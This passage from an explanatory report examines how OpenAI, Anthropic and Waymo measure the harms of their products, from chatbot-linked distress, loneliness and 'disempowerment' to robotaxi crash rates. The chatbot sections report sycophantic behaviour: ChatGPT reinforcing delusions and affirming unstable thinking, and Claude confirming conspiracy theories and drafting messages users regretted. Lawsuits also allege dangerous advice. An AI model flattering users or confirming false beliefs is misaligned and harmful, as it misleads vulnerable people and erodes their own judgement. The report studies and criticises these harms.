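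Among the 28 with AI psychosis, the chatbot had most often reinforced an existing problem, and 17 were having their first psychotic episode. But the study has no comparable group of people who didn't use chatbots, so it cannot show how many would have become ill anyway. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study in which researchers there and at Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records. This could show whether a delusion appeared before or after the conversations about it.

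### Demands for trends and outside checks

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before the estimates came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He said it would therefore relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions and allow erotic content for adults. OpenAI's work on distress helped justify a decision that would probably increase use, at a time when nobody outside the company could check that work.

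Adler argued in a New York Times essay, which also appeared as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that OpenAI should report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as Meta, YouTube and Reddit do for other safety data. Deepfake Watch quotes him as complaining that OpenAI's estimates, when they appeared, came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". The complaint is fair because OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the figures cannot show whether distress was more common during the months when ChatGPT was at its most sycophantic.

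Three former US regulators, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), asked why OpenAI had chosen these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, and how independent its clinicians were. They called for measures that would let the public see whether harm was falling. Their proposals included audits that government agencies would conduct or at least be able to review, and tying part of staff and leaders' pay to safety outcomes. Willison (2025) found "vanishingly little detail" about what the mental health tests contained.

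OpenAI also did not name anyone accountable for the estimates. Heidecke discussed them in interviews, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported in November that Andrea Vallone, a leading researcher on how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, would leave at the end of the year.

OpenAI had warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", because it would keep refining its taxonomies and tools. In October it reported that the 3 October model failed 7.4% of its mental health test. In its report on GPT-5.1 the following month, it put the same model's failure rate at 5.6%. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from the test, the grading or chance. It is reasonable for a company to refine a new measure, but running the old and new versions of the test side by side for a while would preserve the trend.

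Platformer hoped for updated estimates within six months or a year. OpenAI published two updates on its mental health work in the first half of 2026, but neither contained a new estimate of how many users were in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and announced tests that simulate long conversations. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by August, so the number showing signs of psychosis or mania would have stayed at 560,000 only if the rate had fallen from 0.07% to 0.056%. No updated rate is public.

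The May update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), deals with danger that becomes clear only gradually. ChatGPT can now draw on short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. In difficult tests across several conversations, safe replies by the default model improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting scores, so readers cannot tell how often the model still failed. But the change does address a real gap. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, which rating any single reply will miss.

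Outsiders have run their own tests. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. For a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, researchers wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make to ChatGPT and compared the replies with those to 79 ordinary statements, according to The Washington Times (2026). Psychiatric News reported that every version tested responded badly at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in medicine or public health, and that the free version was the most likely to affirm unstable thinking. These tests can check how a model replies, but checking how often users are in distress would require access to data that only OpenAI has.

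### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had been the first state to sue, in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office) accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the new cases as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI, following their settlement with Meta.

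The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the chatbot then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

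Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring the company to change how ChatGPT works. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI's published estimates could not settle them because those estimates don't count the people ChatGPT has harmed or helped.

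Cases like these could affect what companies choose to measure. A company that estimates a risk but doesn't publish the figure may later have to explain why. That is a reason to publish, but it may also lead a cautious legal department to discourage making the estimate at all. A legal duty to measure and report would remove the option of not measuring.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and versions of the model suited to a user's age. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. Its statement gave no figures on how well these features worked. Six days before the suits, Common Sense Media had announced that the teen version failed in five key areas of the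 group's tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

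## OpenAI with MIT, and Anthropic: harm that is slow or thinly spread

A chatbot could make millions of people slightly lonelier, or slightly less inclined to make up their own minds, without having a single conversation that anyone would report. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress would miss most of this harm because they count people who show marked signs of distress in a given week. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for slow effects by following 981 people for four weeks. In 2026, Anthropic looked for thinly spread effects by having its models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. OpenAI and MIT could ask people how lonely they felt, while Anthropic had only the text of each conversation.

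### The four-week trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts made for the study and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation, which were personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as learning to budget) and open-ended. About 109 people completed the trial in each of the nine conditions.

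Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured | Among people who used ChatGPT more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Before the trial | Higher at the end |
| Contact with other people | 0 to 5 | Before the trial | Lower at the end |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week one | Higher at the end |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | End of week one | Higher at the end |

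On average, participants finished the trial less lonely than they began it, but they also had less contact with other people. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after the first week, so any change during that week is missing from the results.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect of the randomly assigned mode or type of conversation. The paper's first version, from March 2025, had reported several effects. For example, voice users were less dependent on the chatbot than text users who had spent the same amount of time with it. But people with a voice mode chose to spend longer with ChatGPT, so voice and text users with equal minutes may be different sorts of people. Comparing them partly undoes the random assignment, so the revised result is safer to rely on.

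Small effects may still exist. For an outcome on a scale, the sample-size formula used earlier for A/B tests becomes:

smallest difference a trial can reliably detect ≈ 4 ÷ √(people per group)

With about 327 people per mode, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary), or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. A change half that size would be too small for most people to notice in themselves, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

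Another weakness is that about 61% of the people recruited did not finish the trial. Those whom the chatbot bored or upset may have been more likely to leave.

### The survey of ChatGPT users

In November 2024 OpenAI also used a pop-up on its website to survey users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of voice mode users.

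The researchers ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and the use of pet names. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. The researchers could compare survey answers with classified conversations for only about 400 people, because each person had to have completed the survey and chatted mostly in English. In that group, people who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection or sought support in their chats more often. This is modest evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

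The most important result was the variation between users, which averages would have hidden. On most of the classifiers, most power users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, while a few showed it in more than half.

### Why heavy use may not be the cause

In the trial, the correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in contact with other people was −0.22. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so time spent accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that change.

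Participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond their daily five minutes. Long conversations may have displaced time with friends, but people who were already losing touch with their friends may also have turned to the chatbot. A new night job could have caused both. Researchers call this problem self-selection, and it can be written as:

gap between heavy and light users = effect of heavier use + gap that would have existed anyway

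The trial measured only the total gap. Some of it would probably have existed anyway, since participants who had less contact with others at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, but that cannot remove the effect of events during the trial, such as a break-up in the second week.

OpenAI's data show how misleading self-selection can be. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, most of the classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned the mode at random, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people emotional, and ChatGPT's own messages showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues concluded that people looking for an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

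A 12-month survey of 2,149 adults in four countries suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. According to PsyPost, the researchers asked every four months about loneliness and about using chatbots for company or advice. Lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later, and people who used them more tended to become lonelier. However, only the first pattern appeared on a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers quoted by PsyPost cautioned against strong conclusions.

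### What four weeks cannot show, and the trials of 2026

Phang and colleagues acknowledged that 28 days may be too short for emotional well-being to change measurably. The assigned topics were also unlike ordinary use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper on the same trial, classified 43% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, against under 10% in the open-ended group.

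The trial's most serious gap was that everyone in it used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether loneliness fell because of the time of year. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a semester-long university trial in which loneliness fell among students with an AI mental health tool, but also fell in the control group. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the tool with the whole improvement. Loneliness fell more steeply with the tool, so it probably did help, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

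Other trials have tested what happens when people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

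Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, equivalent to a typical person moving from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported spending more time with people in person and having more social support, but no significant change in mood or broader well-being. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

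Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This follow-up is weaker evidence, because 76% of the two-week group answered it but only 66% of the one-day group did. The two-week group also reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The two-week group's reports of loneliness could be similarly inaccurate if they expected giving up AI to do them good.

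People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from the break, but their daily minutes of AI use made no detectable difference. This fits an effect that builds up over months or years, which a four-week trial would largely miss, though early adopters may also differ from later users in other ways. The result also suggests that daily minutes, a figure easily available to companies, are a poor proxy for harm.

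A much larger trial found effects in the same direction. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported on a working paper from CESifo, a Munich-based economic research network. The researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group, and ate more meals alone. Osmonbekov did not give the size of these effects, so it is unclear whether they were large enough to matter to a typical person.

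Even with a group that used no AI, such trials cannot identify which feature of a chatbot is responsible for an effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial that can, because it randomly gave 1,400 American adults a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. A company could use the same design to test a warmer personality before launching it.

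The harm a chatbot does also depends on what it replaces. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from UBC Psychology, describes a two-week trial of 296 new university students. Students who texted a randomly chosen peer became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI friend did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. A chatbot may therefore do little harm if it replaces a journal, but it could do more if it replaces a friend.

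### How Anthropic measured disempowerment

Anthropic studied a harm that the people affected may never notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

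The researchers took about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and analysed them in four steps.

1. Screen. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent.
2. Rate. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each form of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.
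3. Describe. Opus 4.5 wrote a short description of what the user and Claude had done.
4. Group. Software gathered similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster.

The analysis relied on Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations without staff reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, describes Clio's safeguards. One model leaves personal details out of its descriptions, the tool drops clusters with too few conversations (for example, under 50), and another model checks each summary for private information. Anthropic's original paper, *Clio* (2024), acknowledges that some personal details could still get through every stage, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community.

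Anthropic, which has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, concedes that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category. It says such errors are hard to catch because this privacy prevents anyone from reading the originals.

The disempowerment study compared the model's ratings with human ratings on a separate set of conversations, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only in the severe cases. The boundary between moderate and severe is therefore uncertain, and so are the headline rates. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have received a full rating.

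### The rates, and why potential is not harm

The next table combines figures from the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary. The rates for mild and moderate cases are approximate.

| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
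| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 of them. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

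About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use. The overall rate could therefore fall because more programmers signed up, even if nothing improved for people asking about relationships. Reporting a quarterly rate for each topic would avoid this.

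"Potential" means that a conversation is the kind that could disempower someone. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most patients benefit from the advice. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may send exactly what they meant but could not put into words.

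The researchers therefore also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned with regrets such as "it wasn't me". Others came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. By the rates in the table, such signs appeared in about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in fifty of those with the same potential to distort actions.

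Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower limits, because many people never return to tell Claude what happened, and someone with a false belief may not know it is false. That is reasonable, but the classifier could also overcount by mistaking a passing remark for evidence of harm. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow users over time. They also did not know what users would have believed or done without Claude.

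### The trend and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers could not measure earlier months in the same way. They instead analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

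The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, which does not fit a sudden change caused by a new model alone. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. More vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models could also have raised the share without any increase in risky conversations. If Claude makes fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people leave a thumbs-down, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

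Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, probably because those signs often included regret. But users who seemed to have accepted a falsehood still tended to rate the conversation well. User approval, which OpenAI had used as a training reward for GPT-4o, is therefore an especially poor safeguard against false beliefs.

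The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as average, so ordinary training for helpfulness and honesty may not reduce disempowerment.

### A place in a quarterly review

The methods suit different parts of a review, and none is enough by itself.

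| Method | What managers would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying conversations | Whether risky conversations are becoming more common, by topic and model | It does not show whether anyone came to harm |
| Surveying users and linking answers to their use | How the heaviest users differ from everyone else | Only volunteers answer, and they choose how much to use the product |
| Running a randomised trial | Whether the product or a particular feature changes people's lives | It is slow and usually too small for rare harm |

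Anthropic could produce a new figure every quarter by using a classifier to rate a random sample of conversations. If it kept only the totals, it could track the trend without storing the conversations for longer. It would need to keep the classifier's instructions the same and, after any change, run the old and new classifiers side by side for a time.

A trial could run once a year. To detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations reliably with a single comparison at the end, a company would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups. If the same share dropped out as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, it would have to recruit about 8,300. Paying $100 to each person who finished, as OpenAI and MIT did, would cost $320,000, a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Time is the larger obstacle, because the company may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

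A trial would be more useful if participants also agreed to have their conversations classified. Researchers could then check whether people with more conversations rated as risky later became lonelier or regretted more decisions. Managers would learn from the result whether the quarterly rate has some value as a leading indicator or whether they should take no comfort from a fall in it.

Neither company is known to have made its study a regular measure. Neither paper sets a date for a repeat or describes a product decision that the results changed. Anthropic calls its work a "first step". OpenAI's regular launch tests for emotional reliance assess the model's replies, so they cannot show whether people become lonelier after months of use.

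Outsiders could do some of this work. In spring 2026 Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design their own study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups saw only aggregated results, and Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop the groups from publishing inconvenient results. None of the three set out to repeat the disempowerment study, though Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions. OpenAI has also published its instructions for detecting emotional signs, so each company could run the other's classifiers on its own conversations and report results using the same definitions.

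## Waymo: injury crashes per mile compared with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can make a good estimate of what would happen without its cars, because police record how often human drivers crash in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Anthropic's researchers did not have a similar estimate of what Claude's users would have believed or done without it.

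Few harm measures are as similar to a revenue figure as Waymo's injury crash rate. It has written definitions, new results appear roughly every quarter, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo also publishes notes on what has changed, such as the federal reporting rules that took effect in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

### How Waymo builds the comparison

The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated vehicles to report their crashes. At first they had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside when entering a car park. Since June 2025 they can leave out the most trivial damage, but they must still report every crash that allegedly injured someone or set off an airbag.

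Exposure is the number of miles the cars drive without a human driver. No federal rule requires companies to disclose this, but Waymo does so voluntarily. Other driverless car companies do not disclose their mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. People outside those companies therefore cannot calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

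Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police crash records and total miles driven in the counties it serves, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68.

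The human benchmark has to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts its own cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

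The result is then simple to calculate:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per million miles ÷ human crashes per million miles)

Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than the rate for human drivers, calculated as 1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77). The counts and confidence intervals in the next table follow from Waymo's published percentages.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
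|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not uncertainty in the human rate. The true uncertainty is larger because the correction for unreported crashes combines several sources and has no simple margin of error.

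Reporting each severity level separately keeps minor injuries from hiding a change in serious ones, which could happen with BP's injury rate. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 93% below the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes that injured cyclists was 86% below. But the figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data omit vehicles that had no contact. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count.

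Earlier results were similar. The two oldest results below come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). The rest come from Waymo's own updates.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Waymo's data page | About 22 million | 73% | Not given |
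| Mid-2025 | Nearly 100 million | 80% | 91% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% | 95% |

The rise from 73% to 82% does not establish that the cars drive better than they used to. The earliest figure covers only Phoenix and San Francisco, and Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to the March 2026 figures. Each row also includes all the miles in the rows above it, so recent changes have only a small effect on the percentage.

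### Harm and benefit in one number

Most companies would need separate measures of harm and benefit, but Waymo can get both from the same data. The harm is the 183 injury crashes its cars had. The benefit is the number that didn't happen:

crashes avoided = miles × (human rate − Waymo's rate)

This gives 841 fewer injury crashes, so the estimated net harm is negative. Mengesha and colleagues argued for using net harm to assess AI incidents generally.

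The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven all of those miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 330. The benefit would disappear only if Waymo's cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced, which is hard to imagine, so it is much more certain that Waymo reduced crashes than how many it prevented.

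### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses the method and publishes the result, and it has an interest in looking safe. The best answer to this objection is an outside study, *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the insurers' institute. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60–75%). They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

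Waymo's injury-crash comparison corrects for the many crashes that human drivers leave unreported. The correction is a national estimate that may overstate human crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries use no correction.

The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, apart from Austin, where Teoh and colleagues had data on few crashes. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90%, whereas Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain why the 35% figure is so low. Teoh and colleagues' figures show a 76% reduction for injury crashes alone, so part of the difference between the analyses comes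 from counting minor crashes.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, weighted towards the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, an average for the whole urban area that isn't corrected for unreported crashes. The narrow confidence intervals don't reflect this fivefold difference. If Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate of 1.49 replaced Waymo's 3.77, the reduction across all cities would be 55% instead of 82%. Because this compares Waymo's city-centre driving with human driving that includes quieter suburbs, 55% is a reasonable low estimate.

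Another objection is that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities has much snow. Waymo's comparison with human drivers accounts for location but not time of day, because there are no public data on how many miles people drive at each hour. The results are good evidence only about city streets in mild weather.

Many of Waymo's cars also have nobody inside who could be hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better than people. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82% too, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the result.

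Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, notes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the cars on the road today may not drive like those that covered many of the earlier miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes for each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total. This is a fair reply, since the cars drove more than 60% of the total miles in the year to June 2026.

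The injury crash rate is an incomplete safety metric. Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter, which should produce about 34 injury crashes, but chance alone could move that number from the low 20s to the mid-40s. A software update that doubled the injury rate would stand out within a quarter, but one that raised it by 20% could go unnoticed for a long time. Waymo approves new software using a separate "safety case", a structured argument with test results that a version is safe enough to release. The crash rate serves as a later check on that process, and there is no direct evidence that it has ever stopped an update or an expansion.

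How safe driverless cars need to be is also debatable. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

### What 271 million miles can establish about deaths

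Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths. Some simple mathematics shows how much driving such a result requires. If cars have fatal accidents at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that they drive *n* miles without one is:

chance of no deaths = (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

This chance drops to 5% when *rn* reaches 3 (more exactly 2.996, which is −ln 0.05). If *n* miles pass without a death, an engineer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above:

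upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, if cars drive n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on their death rate is about 3 ÷ n per mile. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. For the upper limit to be that low, cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. The same rule applies to testers who find no dangerous reply in 10,000 chatbot conversations.

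Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in less than a year and a half, but it does so with paying passengers, so the evidence that might have justified releasing the cars to the public is being collected after their release.

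Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the target, but the rule applies only to a record without deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through 2024, but in January 2025 an empty Waymo was in a fatal crash in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles. With two, it rises to about 578 million.

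At human drivers' death rate per mile, Waymo's mileage would have produced about three deaths. Even at that rate, there would be one death or none about a fifth of the time by chance, so a single death would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate.

The comparison also depends on the benchmark, because RAND's rate counts deaths on all roads, whereas Waymo's other comparisons count vehicles in crashes on city streets. Using the second method, Teoh and colleagues' data give a human rate of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. One fatal crash where six were likely would be fairly strong evidence in Waymo's favour, but three would not be. Waymo's data page does not give a separate count of fatal crashes.

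Even a correct count of crashes may not show who was at fault. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a car hit a man in Dallas, and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include a case like this, whether the vehicle in the opposite lane was a Waymo or had a human driver.

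More precise claims need much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, and about 11 billion to show reliably that self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's true death rate is 82% below RAND's human rate, matching its record on injuries, then 435 million miles would give it roughly a four-in-five chance of showing that its cars are safer. At its current pace, it would reach that distance in spring 2027. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND's bell-curve approximation is inaccurate when there are few deaths, so the four-in-five estimate uses exact probabilities for small counts.

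### Failures that cause no crash

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident in the city, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

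Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed a crash rate. Waymo's comparison would have excluded them even if someone had been hurt, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to report a separate result for freeways. The company was expanding onto freeways before its best harm measure could cover them, although it had tested there for years.

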